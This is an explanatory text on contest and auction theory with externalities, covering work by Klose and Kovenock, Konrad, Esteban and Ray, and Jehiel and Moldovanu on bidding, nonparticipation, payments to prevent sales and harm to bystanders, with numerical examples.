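Klose and Kovenock (2014), in *The All-Pay Auction with Complete Information and Identity-Dependent Externalities*, show that Siegel's description of payoffs no longer holds once players care which rival wins. An ally has a reach of 1 against the opponent and 0.5 against its partner, so it has no fixed place in a ranking. The amount it would pay to win depends on who else is bidding, and their bids depend on what it does. Different equilibria can therefore give the same player different payoffs. Klose and Kovenock also found examples where players do better in an all-pay auction and others where they do better when only the winner pays, so there is no general rule about which format is better for them.

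The same article gives the exact condition under which an equilibrium with only two active players exists. Repeating the centrist's calculation for any pair of bidders gives a test. It uses how often each would win if the two bid only against each other, and the highest bid either would make. An outsider is certain to win by matching that highest bid, and if that isn't worthwhile, no smaller bid is. The outsider's gain from winning is the average of its reach against each of the two, weighted by how often each would have won. If this average is no more than the highest bid, the outsider stays out.

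For left, centre and right, left and right can be the only bidders because the centre's average reach of 0.5 is below the highest bid of 0.75. Left and centre cannot be the only bidders because they would bid no more than 0.5, which is below the right's average reach of 0.625 against them. In the alliance, the idle ally can stay out because its average reach of 0.75 is below the highest bid of 1.

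This also explains why small externalities don't change the usual result, as Klose and Kovenock found. With Anne at 100, Bob at 50 and Carol at 30, Carol is 20 short of wanting to bid. Disliking a victory by Anne slightly more than one by Bob would not make up that difference.

### Owning part of a rival

Contestants can change how much a rival's victory hurts them, for example by buying part of the rival. In *Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions*, Konrad (2005) studies firms that own a minority share in a competitor without any control over it. The share reduces the owner's loss if that competitor wins, but not if another does.

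Suppose three firms value a contract at 100, 98 and 80. With no shareholdings, the third firm stays out and the other two compete away almost all of the contract's value, leaving the first with an expected profit of 2 and the second with none. If the first firm buys 1% of the second, their joint profit falls to about 1.5. The first firm now has slightly less reason to win, which encourages the second, so the second bids nothing only 1% of the time instead of 2%.

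A large stake, by contrast, can make it better for the first firm to stay out. If it owns 40% of the second firm, it would pay at most 60.8 to take the contract from that firm, but still up to 100 to take it from the third. The average is about 77, weighted by how often each of the other two would win. Since they bid up to 80, the first firm does better by not bidding. The second firm then expects 18, of which the first receives 7.2. That is more than the 2 it made as a bidder, before subtracting what it paid for the shares.

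The two firms profit because the first has bound itself not to compete, but the customer does worse. The firm that values the contract most never wins it, and the firm that values it least wins 41% of the time. For stakes between about 20% and 34%, no equilibrium has only two active bidders, and Konrad does not find a full solution.

If the second firm owns part of the first, the effect on who wins can be better. With a 10% stake, the second firm would pay up to 88 instead of 98 to beat the first. The first firm's expected profit rises from 2 to 12, and it wins 56% of the time instead of 51%. Konrad concludes that competition authorities may have reason to treat the two kinds of shareholding differently, even though both can raise the firms' profits.

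### When the contestants are groups

The number of centrists makes no difference in Klose and Kovenock's auction, but it can matter a great deal if people in the middle act together. *Conflict and Distribution* (Esteban and Ray, 1999) extends Linster's lottery model to groups that want different outcomes for a whole society. A group's chance of getting its way equals its share of the resources all groups contribute. Each extra unit a member contributes is a greater burden than the last, so a large group can raise a given amount with less total burden by spreading it across more members.

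One of their cases puts two radical groups of equal size on either side of a centre. Members of neighbouring groups lose a if the neighbour wins, and members of the radical groups lose b, which is larger, if the opposite radicals win. Esteban and Ray call a situation extremist if the radicals supply more than their share of the effort relative to their numbers. This happens when each radical group's share of the population exceeds

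n* = a / (b + 2a)

With Linster's values, a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, so the threshold is 28.6%. If the three groups are equal in size and the burden on each member rises with the square of their effort, each radical group supplies about 35% of the total effort. If each radical group has 20% of the population, it supplies 18%. Its members still have more to lose than the centrists do, but because there are so few of them, each would have to bear a heavier burden to match the centrists' total effort. Esteban and Ray call this a discouragement effect.

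The result depends heavily on the assumption that members don't free-ride but work as hard as the interests of their whole group require. Esteban and Ray admit that this isn't entirely satisfactory. If people decide for themselves, many will leave the work to others. Klose and Kovenock note that an all-pay auction between three such groups has an equilibrium in which only the member of each group with the most at stake bids, if anyone in that group does. A large centre then has no advantage over a small one, and the three-player results apply again.

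*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2011) found that three measures of a country's ethnic divisions correlate significantly with conflict. It also used a later version of the theory to infer how cohesively ethnic groups act. How much group members free-ride is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one conflict to another.

Esteban and Ray also show that adding a third group can increase total effort when hostility is not mutual. In their example, each of three groups loses 1 if the rival it mildly dislikes wins and 16 if the rival it strongly dislikes wins. The strong dislikes run in a circle, so none is mutual. If only two of the groups exist, one of them stands to lose only 1, and total effort cannot exceed 1 on the model's scale. With three equal groups, total effort rises to 1.37 because every group now has a rival it strongly dislikes.

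When hostility is mutual, by contrast, Esteban and Ray find that conflict is greatest with two equal camps. Klose and Kovenock's definition of a radical also relies on mutual hostility. Real contests can easily fall outside these results. For example, a firm may ruin a small competitor by winning a patent but be barely affected if the competitor wins it instead.

### Bidding in the laboratory

Klose and Roman Sheremeta tested both auction formats in a laboratory experiment, which Klose describes in *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities*. Three players in symmetric positions, who all knew one another's values, bid in auctions where either everyone paid or only the winner did. Depending on the treatment, a victory benefited other players, harmed them, or did neither.

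Theory predicted that the two formats would raise the same revenue on average, but they did not when winning harmed others. In the all-pay auctions, average bids were very close to the prediction when the externality was positive, but significantly higher when it was negative or absent. Harm alone therefore cannot explain the overbidding in the harmful contests, since players also overbid when there was no externality.

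Experienced players' bids also clustered around two levels, although the equilibrium required them to be spread evenly. Klose finds that loss aversion explains this pattern well. Someone who hates losing money has good reason to avoid middling bids, which cost a fair amount and often lose. Loss aversion may also explain why the students in the 180-token experiment bid more to keep a prize than to gain one.

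The players in this experiment had symmetric positions, so it did not test the prediction that centrists give up. A test would require one of the three players to have a smaller stake than the other two.

### Which rule fits which contest

Klose and Kovenock recommend the lottery rule for conflicts with a large random element, and the all-pay auction for those in which chance matters little once everyone has chosen how much to spend. Konrad's examples of the second kind include advertising for market share, architectural competitions and the "beauty contests" in which some governments award radio spectrum to the firm with the best proposal. He also includes markets where customers all want to use the same product, so one firm is likely to end up with nearly the whole market.

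Contests differ in how reliably the stronger rival wins. A government that scores proposals by published criteria may reliably choose the best, but an architect entering a design competition cannot know what the jury will like. Research is often closer to a lottery, since a well-funded laboratory can lose a patent to a smaller one with a lucky idea. In a war, weather or a commander's mistake can undo a large advantage in soldiers.

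The role of luck in a contest may also change over time. When two firms start developing rival technologies, the outcome may depend mostly on luck, because nobody knows which approach will work. Once both have working products, it may depend much more on which firm spends more to win customers.

A centrist may stay out of a contest even when luck still plays a large part in the outcome. For left, centre and right with γ at 0.5, staying out becomes an equilibrium for the centre once the power in Tullock's general formula, which is 1 in the plain lottery, reaches about 1.08. At that power, a contestant who spends 60 against a rival's 40 wins 61% of the time, compared with 60% in the plain lottery. No observer of a real contest could measure the role of luck precisely enough to detect this difference, so the lottery model's prediction that the centre keeps a 20% chance is fragile.

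The prediction that radicals spend more than centrists is more robust. It holds under both rules in Linster's two examples, and fails in Esteban and Ray's model only when the radical groups are small and the larger centre acts as a single group.

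## Staying out, and paying to prevent a winner

In a lottery contest or an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids and also suffer the harm. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays, so a bidder who tries and fails to stop a feared rival pays nothing. The winner's payment also goes to a seller instead of being used up. But as Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) write in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, no one can "escape to the moon", so staying out still does not protect a bidder from the harm.

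The patent earns its owner 100 and costs the loser 100, so each of two firms would bid up to 200 in an ordinary auction. The winner would pay the seller 200, leaving both firms with −100.

The item at auction also has an owner, who decides whether to sell and to whom. Bidders can therefore influence the outcome without bidding, by withdrawing before the auction starts or by paying the owner not to sell.

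### What a bidder will pay depends on the alternative

Jehiel and Moldovanu set out the harms in a matrix with an entry for every pair of winner and victim. Write πᵢ for what the object is worth to buyer i, and aᵢⱼ for the harm that i's winning does to j. (The winner comes first here, whereas in vᵢⱼ it came second.) If nobody buys, everyone gets zero. The most that buyer i would pay to win when j would otherwise do so is

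πᵢ + aⱼᵢ

which is i's prize spread against j. With two buyers, the one with the larger spread wins and pays about as much as the other's spread. With three or more, a buyer may have a different limit for each rival, so its bid depends on which rival it expects to win if it doesn't.

Buyers' expectations about who will win can change the outcome. Suppose three buyers submit sealed bids, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and the object is worth 20 to each. Buyers 1 and 2 would harm each other by 10, and either would harm buyer 3 by 6. Buyer 3 would harm each of them by only 2. In one equilibrium, buyers 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, and both bid about 30. Each ends up with about −10, whichever of them wins. Buyer 3 would pay at most 26 to keep them from winning, so it loses and suffers a harm of 6.

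In another equilibrium, buyers 1 and 2 expect buyer 3 to win. Preventing that is worth 22 to each of them, so they bid 22, and buyer 3 wins by bidding slightly more. All three then end up with about −2. The buyers are the same as before, but the winner is different and the price is 8 lower. Without such harms, the buyer with the highest value would win in every equilibrium.

### A winner that should have stayed out

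Jehiel and Moldovanu add a stage before the auction in which the buyers decide, all at once, whether to take part. They find conditions under which the buyer who would win does better by staying away. The following harms meet those conditions, if the object is again worth 20 to each buyer:

| | Harm to buyer 1 | Harm to buyer 2 | Harm to buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If buyer 1 wins | – | 3 | 8 |
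| If buyer 2 wins | 5 | – | 2 |
| If buyer 3 wins | 10 | 4 | – |

Buyers 1 and 3 fear each other most. Buyer 1 would pay up to 30 to stop buyer 3 from winning, and buyer 3 would pay up to 28 to stop buyer 1. If everyone enters, buyer 1 wins at about 28 and nets −8. Bidding less wouldn't help, because buyer 3 would then win and buyer 1 would lose 10.

If buyer 1 stays out, buyer 3 has less to fear. It would pay only 22 to stop buyer 2, who would pay 24 to stop it, so buyer 2 wins at about 22. Buyer 1 suffers a harm of 5, which is still better than −8. The results for each possible set of entrants are:

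| Who enters | Winner and price | Buyer 1 gets | Buyer 2 gets | Buyer 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Buyer 1 at 28 | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Buyers 2 and 3 | Buyer 2 at 22 | −5 | −2 | −2 |
| Buyers 1 and 3 | Buyer 1 at 28 | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Buyers 1 and 2 | Buyer 1 at 23 | −3 | −3 | −8 |

Buyer 1's withdrawal helps all three buyers at the seller's expense. It also means the object goes to buyer 2 instead of buyer 1, which raises its total value to the three buyers, after subtracting the harms, from 9 to 13.

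Entering and bidding zero would not have the same effect. If buyer 2 were about to win at 22, buyer 1 would want to outbid it, since winning at just over 22 would leave buyer 1 with about −2 instead of −5. Buyer 3 would foresee this and bid up to 28 again. Buyer 1 therefore has to make itself unable to bid, and the others have to know this.

Some auctions make it easy for a bidder to commit to staying out. Many tenders require bidders to buy the documents and deposit a security bond by a fixed deadline, and a firm that misses the deadline cannot bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that an American sports team could commit itself not to bid for a quarterback by first hiring another one, or by spending close to the league's budget limit. They don't know whether any team has done so for this reason, and an outsider could hardly tell. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and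 Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) notes that a seller can defeat the tactic by keeping the list of bidders secret, although secrecy may have other drawbacks.

### Letting a less dangerous rival win

A buyer that expects to lose may also gain by staying out. Suppose that the object is worth 20 to each of three buyers. As before, buyer 1 would harm buyer 3 by 8 if it won, and buyer 3 would harm buyer 1 by 10. Buyer 1 would also harm buyer 2 by 4, while buyer 2 would harm buyer 1 by 2 and buyer 3 by 5. If all three enter, buyer 1 bids high to keep buyer 3 from winning and outbids it, so buyer 3 suffers 8. If buyer 3 stays out, buyer 2 can beat buyer 1 at about 22, and buyer 3 suffers only 5.

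Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this with the fight over the French mineral water company Perrier in 1992. The food group BSN and Italy's Agnelli family, which owned Fiat, had been fighting for control of Perrier for months when BSN proposed that Nestlé, a powerful rival of BSN, should get the company. *The Economist* explained that BSN's boss feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé. BSN then sold its minority stake in Perrier to Nestlé and so left the contest permanently.

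The model fits the story well, but besides the equilibrium in which buyer 3 withdraws, it has a second in which buyer 2 stays out and buyer 1 wins. BSN avoided that risk by dealing with Nestlé directly, which buyers in the model cannot do.

### Patents bought to be left unused

Sometimes the winner has no use for the object. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider three firms that make the same product, one of them at a higher cost than the others. A new patent would lower only that firm's costs. The other two would gain nothing from owning the patent, but they would lose sales if the high-cost firm got it.

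In a simple example using their formulas, the market price is 100 minus total output, the two efficient firms produce at a cost of 20 per unit, and the third firm's cost is 44. The patent would cut that cost to 40. The third firm's profit would rise from 4 to 25, so it would pay up to 21. Each efficient firm's profit would fall from 676 to 625, so each would pay up to 51 to keep the patent away from the third firm. One of them can buy it for about 21 and leave it unused.

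Both efficient firms want this to happen, but each would prefer the other to pay. If both enter the auction, the one that buys the patent would have done better to stay out and let the other buy it. The model therefore has no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to enter.

The weaker firm will win the patent only if the improvement is large. In this example, it would outbid its rivals only if the patent cut its cost to below 28. Jehiel and Moldovanu see this as an explanation for "sleeping patents", modest improvements that end up with firms that don't use them. Customers then pay 46 per unit instead of 45. But if the weaker firm used the patent, the firms' combined profits would fall by more than customers would gain, so leaving this patent unused does not make society as a whole worse off.

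Selling more licences can make it easier for incumbents to keep an entrant out. In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu describe work with Heidrun Hoppe on auctions of licences that an entrant also wants. If two licences are for sale, each of two incumbents can buy one, so neither has to pay for both, and the entrant may get none.

Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*, tested whether bidders leave it to someone else to block a harmful winner. In groups of three students at a university in Chengdu, China, two played incumbents and one an entrant. Each had a private value between 0 and 100, and each incumbent lost 70 if the entrant won. In one version, the price rose steadily and students dropped out until one was left. Theory predicts that an incumbent with a value of 50 or less will try to drop out at once,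 hoping that the other incumbent will stay in and outbid the entrant.

Such incumbents left at or before the start 35% of the time. Many others stayed until the price reached their own value, as they would in an auction without the harm. But once only one incumbent and the entrant remained, the incumbent was generally willing to bid its value plus 70, as predicted. The entrant won 9% of these auctions, and 20% when the students submitted sealed bids, where an incumbent cannot see whether the other is still bidding.

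Entrants often bid more than the object was worth to them, which theory did not predict. When an entrant was the second to drop out, it did so above its own value 69% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute this to spite. An entrant could push up the price fairly safely, knowing that the incumbent had good reason to keep bidding. The entrant made no money from this, but a seller able to push up the price in the same way would profit.

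### Why side payments rarely settle the matter

Buyers may fail to reach a deal even when the harm from a sale is larger than the benefit. They could pay the most dangerous buyer to withdraw, pay the seller to keep the object, or compensate the losers, but Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that no such agreement is stable unless one buyer values the object far more than the others do and far more than the harm it would cause.

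They call an agreement unstable if some group could break it and make everyone in the group better off, whatever the others did in response. That condition makes the standard lenient, so an agreement that fails it will fail any stricter one.

If all the buyers agree not to buy and no money changes hands, the seller and any buyer who wants the object can strike a private deal that leaves both better off. If the buyers instead pay the seller to keep the object, they can do better by stopping the payments and all refusing to buy. The seller cannot force anyone to take the object, so it loses the payments and still has no sale. But the buyers are then back to the agreement without payments, which the seller and one buyer would break.

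A sale is no easier to protect from side deals. In the example where the winner should stay out, the object does the most good with buyer 2, who would harm buyers 1 and 3 by 7 in total. At any price above 13, buyer 2 gains less than 7 from buying, so the other two can pay it to withdraw. At a price of 13 or less, buyer 1 can offer the seller more, since stopping buyer 2 is worth 25 to it, so no price prevents both deals. In general, a sale is protected only if the winner's value is at least twice the total harm the winner causes, so that neither the seller nor the winner is worth bribing, and is also high enough to beat every rival offer.

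Jehiel and Moldovanu mention the competition to build a high-speed railway between Seoul and Pusan. The French and German governments tried to persuade GEC-Alsthom and Siemens to form a joint venture, which would have reduced competition in the bidding and let them share the profits, but both firms refused. Their refusal is consistent with the theorem, though firms turn down joint ventures for many other reasons.

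The theorem covers cases where every group is free to leave and make a better deal, so it does not rule out agreements that a court or government can enforce.

### Charging everyone for a sale that never happens

A seller who can set the rules in advance is in a much stronger position. Jehiel and colleagues open *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. One estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but worried that other countries might get them.

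Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear arms and in 1994 received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts. The payments were not simply a price for refusing to sell, because some of the money covered dismantling and Ukraine also saved the cost of upkeep. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their model adds an economic element to the explanation.

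In the model, the seller announces a procedure and the buyers decide simultaneously whether to accept it. The seller cannot charge a buyer who refuses or force that buyer to take the object. But the seller can threaten that if one buyer refuses, the object will go to whichever other buyer would harm the refusing buyer most.

Let aⁱ stand for buyer i's worst fear, the largest harm it could suffer from another buyer's victory. Refusing to take part leaves the buyer with −aⁱ. It will therefore accept any arrangement that leaves it slightly better off than that, and the seller can charge it almost the whole difference. If k gets the object, it pays πₖ + aᵏ, and every other buyer j pays aʲ − aₖⱼ, which is its worst fear minus the harm it actually suffers. If nobody gets the object, everyone pays the full amount of their worst fear. The seller chooses the better of the two, so its revenue is

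R = Σᵢ aⁱ + max{0, maxᵢ (πᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ)}

The first part is the sum of the worst harm each buyer fears from another buyer winning. The second is the most a sale could add, which is the winner's value minus the total harm the winner does to the other buyers. If that difference is negative for every possible winner, the seller keeps the object and still collects the first part.

Suppose buyer 1 values a weapon at 10 and, by owning it, would harm each of the other two buyers by 50. Buyers 2 and 3 each value it at only 1 and would harm each of the other buyers by 5. A sale to buyer 1 would create a net loss of 90, and a sale to either of the others would create a net loss of 9, so the seller keeps the weapon. It collects 5 from buyer 1 and 50 from each of the others for not selling, a total of 105. In an ordinary auction, the seller would receive only about 15, which buyer 2 or 3 would pay to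 keep the weapon from buyer 1.

If buyer 1 valued the weapon at 150, the seller would sell it to buyer 1 for 155. Buyers 2 and 3 would then pay nothing but suffer harm of 50 each, the same loss as when they each paid 50 to prevent the sale.

The outcome is always the best one for the seller and buyers taken together. In the 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu relate this to the Coase theorem, the argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. But the seller takes all the gain. Even though nothing happens, the three buyers lose 105, whereas they would have had zero if there were no seller and no weapon.

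A boycott would help the buyers, since the seller can't sell if they all refuse. But if everyone else refused, buyer 1 could accept and get the weapon for slightly less than 10, so the boycott would collapse. Side payments could keep the buyers in the boycott, but Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller can respond to any collusive agreement it anticipates with a procedure that gives some members a reason to leave.

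*Money for nothing* extends the result to a seller with several identical items, such as online advertising space, that would harm a buyer if its rivals got them. If there are enough buyers, the seller allocates nothing and the buyers still pay.

### What private information changes

The seller in these examples knows every value and every harm. Jehiel and colleagues also consider buyers who privately know what the object is worth to them and how much harm they would do to others. A buyer's report of that harm is of little use to the seller, because every buyer would claim to be harmless if doing so improved their chance of winning. So the seller has to rely on the average harm.

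Their worked example has two buyers. Each buyer's value and harm are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. The seller does best by selling to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75, and otherwise keeping the object. Without the harm, the threshold would be 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.75 or less has no chance of winning but still pays 0.375. The seller collects about 1.11 on average, more than the object could be worth to either buyer.

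The seller now sells too little in some cases and too much in others. If the higher value is 0.7 and that buyer would cause harm of only 0.1, the seller refuses a sale that would create a net gain of 0.6. If the value is 0.8 and the harm is 1, the seller makes a sale that creates a net loss of 0.2. Sellers without perfect information often sell too little because they hold out for a higher price, but selling too much happens only because of the harm.

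Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, study buyers that know how much each rival's victory would harm them but not how much harm their own victory would cause. Nobody else can tell the seller which rival a buyer fears most, so the seller has to fix its threat in advance. In a symmetric auction where the object is always sold and the winner pays the second-highest bid, buyers bid their own value plus the average harm they expect if another buyer wins. A buyer that fears one rival intensely but not the others therefore bids too little if that rival is about to win, and too much if another is.

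### Threats, victims and extortion

The seller's income depends on threats it might not want to carry out. Suppose buyer 2 refuses to pay its 50 for the weapon. Under the rules, the seller must then sell the weapon to buyer 1 for about 15. But the seller could keep the weapon and still collect up to 55 from buyers 1 and 3. If buyer 2 expected the seller to choose the larger sum, it would refuse to pay, and buyer 3 could reason the same way. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the seller's ability to commit as critical.

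Buyers also need to believe that the seller will not take their money and sell later. Destroying weapons solves this problem, since Ukraine could not sell missiles it had dismantled. A promise not to sell a patent or a forest is harder to trust. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, analyse owners who cannot commit to future actions. They find that the initial owner's identity does not affect who ends up with the object, but that the final owner may be the wrong one.

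In an example from the 2005 survey, the total value after subtracting the harms is 6.5 if firm 1 uses the object and 6.1 if firm 2 does, but firm 2 always ends up with it. Just before the deadline, firm 1 can profitably sell to firm 2 at the expense of firms 3 and 4, which would like to stop the sale but are left out of the deal. Giving every firm a veto over every transfer would restore the efficient outcome.

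Payments may also fail because the victims prefer to wait. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, studies an owner who is tempted to cut down a forest and a buyer who wants it preserved. If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, the owner leaves the trees alone. But as long as the trees are safe, the buyer has no reason to pay. The result is an equilibrium in which each acts at random.

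Suppose the timber is worth 10 to the owner, the standing forest is worth 30 to the buyer, the price is halfway between the two, and both sides value next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. Each year that the forest survives, there is an 11% chance that the buyer buys it. If the buyer doesn't, there is a 17% chance that the owner cuts it down. The forest has only a 43% chance of being saved, although it is worth three times as much standing as cut down. This result depends on the buyer being able to avoid negotiating. Harstad notes that if the buyer had to negotiate with the owner, the two would agree at once.

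Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller knows who the victims are and can threaten each one separately. Without individual threats, each victim can leave the payment to the others, as the incumbents in the Chengdu experiment often did. People who suffer from the outcome but don't bid may be too scattered to pay. Victims also can't always pay the right person. For example, Jehiel and colleagues find it hard to imagine a credible agreement in which the United States paid potential buyers of nuclear material not to buy.

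Paying for restraint also rewards anyone who can make a threat worse. In the weapon example, if buyer 1 would harm each of the others by 60 instead of 50, the seller would collect another 20 for not selling. Harstad's forest owner has a similar incentive. Building roads that raised the value of the timber from 10 to 15 would increase the owner's expected payoff from about 11.1 to 16.7, because the buyer would have to buy more readily to keep the forest standing. Making the forest more valuable to the buyer would not increase the owner's payoff.

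People and firms sometimes set out to cause harm so that others will pay them to stop. Kelly's *Strategic Spillovers* examines cases from the "livery stable scam" in nineteenth-century Chicago to "pollution entrepreneurs" in twenty-first-century China. Jehiel and Moldovanu's models take the harms as given, so they leave out this incentive to create them. Paying the owners of dangerous things not to sell them may prevent those sales and still increase the number of dangerous things whose owners have to be paid.

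### Contests without a seller

In a race to make a discovery or a war over territory, the prize usually has no owner who can withhold it. Without one, nobody can charge all the potential victims for a guarantee that there will be no winner. The contestants can still pay one another to drop out, but that may only reduce the effort they spend without preventing a winner.

Suppose three firms compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and each loser suffers 100. Each firm spends 44 and expects −78. If two of them pay the third to leave, they expect −50 each before the payment. They gain enough to compensate the third, which is certain to suffer 100 once it leaves. One of the remaining two can then pay the other to leave as well and take the prize with almost no spending, but the two losers still suffer 200 between them.

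To prevent that harm, all three firms would have to stay out, but any one of them could then break the agreement and take the prize for almost nothing. With no owner who could refuse to sell to that firm, the contestants would need a way to detect that it had resumed the race and stop it before it won.

Withdrawing alone is also less useful in a lottery contest. If the three buyers in the auction example where the winner should stay out competed in a lottery contest with the same values and harms, buyer 1's expected payoff would be about −3.6 if it competed and −7.4 if it stayed out. Its withdrawal from the auction ensured that buyer 2 would win, but in the lottery contest buyer 3, whose win would harm it most, would still have a 48% chance of winning.

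## Harm to bystanders, which no contestant counts

A firm that fears a rival's victory can bid more, withdraw or pay someone, so its fear affects the contest. Villagers downwind of a planned factory may be unable to do any of these. Suppose two companies compete in a lottery contest for the only licence to build the factory. The licence is worth 100 to either company, and the smoke will do the villagers harm valued at B. Each company spends 25 whether B is 0 or 1,000.

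Each company chooses its effort to maximize its own payoff, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus what it spends. The villagers' loss is not part of that payoff, and the villagers do nothing that would change the companies' chances, costs or reward. B therefore does not appear in the condition that determines each company's effort, and any efforts that form an equilibrium when B is 0 still form one when B is 1,000.

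This argument doesn't depend on the lottery rule. In an all-pay auction, the companies bid 50 each on average however much smoke reaches the village, and the smoke doesn't affect whether a third company enters. It also doesn't matter whether the companies are risk-averse or know each other's values. The conclusion can fail only if the companies care about the villagers, somebody makes the companies pay for the smoke, or the villagers act.

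### A loss that both contestants share

A harm may leave effort unchanged even when the contestants bear it. Suppose instead that the factory will pollute a river both companies use, costing each of them 40 whichever one builds it. The prize spread is still 100, so each company still spends 25.

Someone who saw only the companies' spending could not tell the contest with the polluted river from the one with smoke over the village, but the companies' expected payoffs differ. With the smoke, each company expects to gain 25, however large B is, so the two have no reason to seek an agreement not to build the factory. With the river, each expects to lose 15, so both would prefer that nobody built it. That gives them a reason to seek an agreement, though they might fail to reach or keep one.

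The shared loss no longer cancels out if the contest may end without a winner. If the organiser keeps 25 lottery tickets, for example, the river may stay clean, but more effort by either company makes that less likely. The pollution therefore lowers each company's effort from about 21.7 to 14.8. Smoke over the village would leave effort at 21.7 because it harms neither company.

Harm to the winner can also have no effect on how much the contestants spend. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) restates a model of war by Garfinkel and Skaperdas in which war destroys a fraction of the resources the two sides have not spent on fighting, and the winner takes the rest. Each side spends a quarter of the combined resources, whatever that fraction is. If the two sides have 200 between them, each spends 50, and the winner gets 100 if the war destroys nothing or 50 if it destroys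 half. Destruction makes victory less valuable, but it reduces by the same proportion the value of the resources a side could save by spending less on fighting.

### Moving the same damage around

MacKenzie (2009), in *Controlling externalities in the presence of rent seeking*, studies contests for a prize whose use affects other people. When the effects are harmful, contestants spend more if the effects are relatively more "global". The prize spread suggests why, since damage that stays with the winner makes winning less attractive, whereas damage that reaches the losers makes losing worse. If the winner's use of a prize of 100 does 40 of damage in total, two rivals in a lottery contest fare as follows:

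| Who bears the damage | Each contestant spends | Each contestant expects | Bystanders get | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Both contestants, 20 each | 25 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| The loser | 35 | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| Bystanders | 25 | 25 | −40 | 10 |

Damage of 40 causes a smaller total loss when it falls on bystanders than when it falls on the loser, because the contestants don't spend anything to avoid damage to bystanders. But nothing in the contest limits that damage. Both contestants would carry on as before even if it exceeded 100, whereas nobody would compete if the winner had to bear that much.

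### Adding up the losses

A full account of a contest starts with the prize and subtracts every loss. With n equal rivals, a prize of V, a harm of D to each loser, a harm of B to bystanders and total effort of E, everyone together gets

V − (n − 1)D − B − E

This assumes that the effort does nothing but decide who wins. In the example of the factory and the smoke, V is 100, D is zero and E is 50, which leaves 50 − B.

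Whether the contest is a mistake depends on what would happen without it. If somebody would build the factory anyway, the villagers would still lose B, and the only avoidable waste is the companies' effort of 50. A government could prevent that waste by drawing lots to choose the builder.

If the government could refuse to license any factory, the best choice would also depend on the harm. When B is below 50, even holding the contest is better than having no factory. When B is between 50 and 100, the factory is still worth having if the government gives the licence away, but a contest would use up more than the net benefit. When B is above 100, nobody should build the factory, even if the companies would spend nothing on competing. More generally, nobody should get the prize if the harms to losers and bystanders exceed its value.

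Even when somebody is certain to win, the harm may depend on who wins. Suppose a licence to build a factory is worth 100 to either Anne or Bob, but Anne's factory would cost the villagers 10 and Bob's would cost them 80. Giving the licence to Anne would produce a total gain of 90, counting the villagers' loss. In a contest, each wins half the time, the villagers lose 45 on average, and the contestants spend 50 competing, so the total gain averages only 5. If Bob's factory is dirtier because he saves money on filters, the licence may be worth more to him than to Anne. If it were worth 120 to him, he would win 55% of the time.

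Rent dissipation is 50% however large B is, and the two companies' expected payoffs add up to 50 in every case, so neither figure reflects the harm to bystanders.

The optimal sale in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* also leaves out harm to bystanders, because it is best only for the seller and the buyers. If buyer 1 values the weapon at 150 and would harm each of the other two buyers by 50, the sale creates a net gain of 50. If the sale also harms a country that isn't a buyer by 60, the seller still sells, and the net result is a loss of 10.

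Monopoly always fails the test if the alternative is a competitive market with the same costs. Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competition would lower the price to 20. A monopolist charges 60 and earns 1,600, but its customers lose 2,400. If two firms compete for the monopoly in a lottery contest, they spend 800 in total, so the firms and customers together are 1,600 worse off than in a competitive market. Half of that loss is the contest spending, and the other half is the part of the customers' loss that nobody gains.

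### When the effort itself does harm

Effort can harm bystanders before anyone wins. Weapons, for example, can endanger people as soon as a state has them, though lobbying for a licence may hurt nobody. If each unit of effort did 0.5 of harm to bystanders, two rivals for a prize of 100 would still spend 25 each, because the harm falls on others. The bystanders would lose 25 in total.

They may respond if their rival's effort harms them. Chowdhury and Sheremeta let each contestant's payoff depend on the rival's effort, with one rate for the winner and another for the loser. Suppose that each unit the rival spends costs a contestant w if it wins and l if it loses. Their formula for effort in a lottery contest between two equals then becomes

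e = V / (4 + w − l)

If w and l are equal, they cancel out and each contestant spends V/4, just as in a harmless contest. Each expects a payoff of (1 − l)e, which falls as the harm grows even though effort doesn't change. The two-player version of the contest in Lee and Kang (1998), *Collective contests with externalities*, is also a special case of Chowdhury and Sheremeta's model.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2012), in *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, solve the corresponding problem for all-pay auctions between two equal players. One of their examples is an innovation contest in which each firm's research helps its rival. If the help is the same for the winner and the loser, Baye and colleagues find, the firms bid exactly as they would in a standard all-pay auction. Their formulas also allow for harm. For a prize of 100, when each unit of the rival's effort does a harm of 1, the two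 models give:

| Who suffers from the rival's effort | Lottery: each spends | Lottery: each expects | All-pay auction: each spends on average | All-pay auction: each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contestant | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Both contestants | 25 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Only the loser | 33.3 | 0 | 71.8 | −71.8 |
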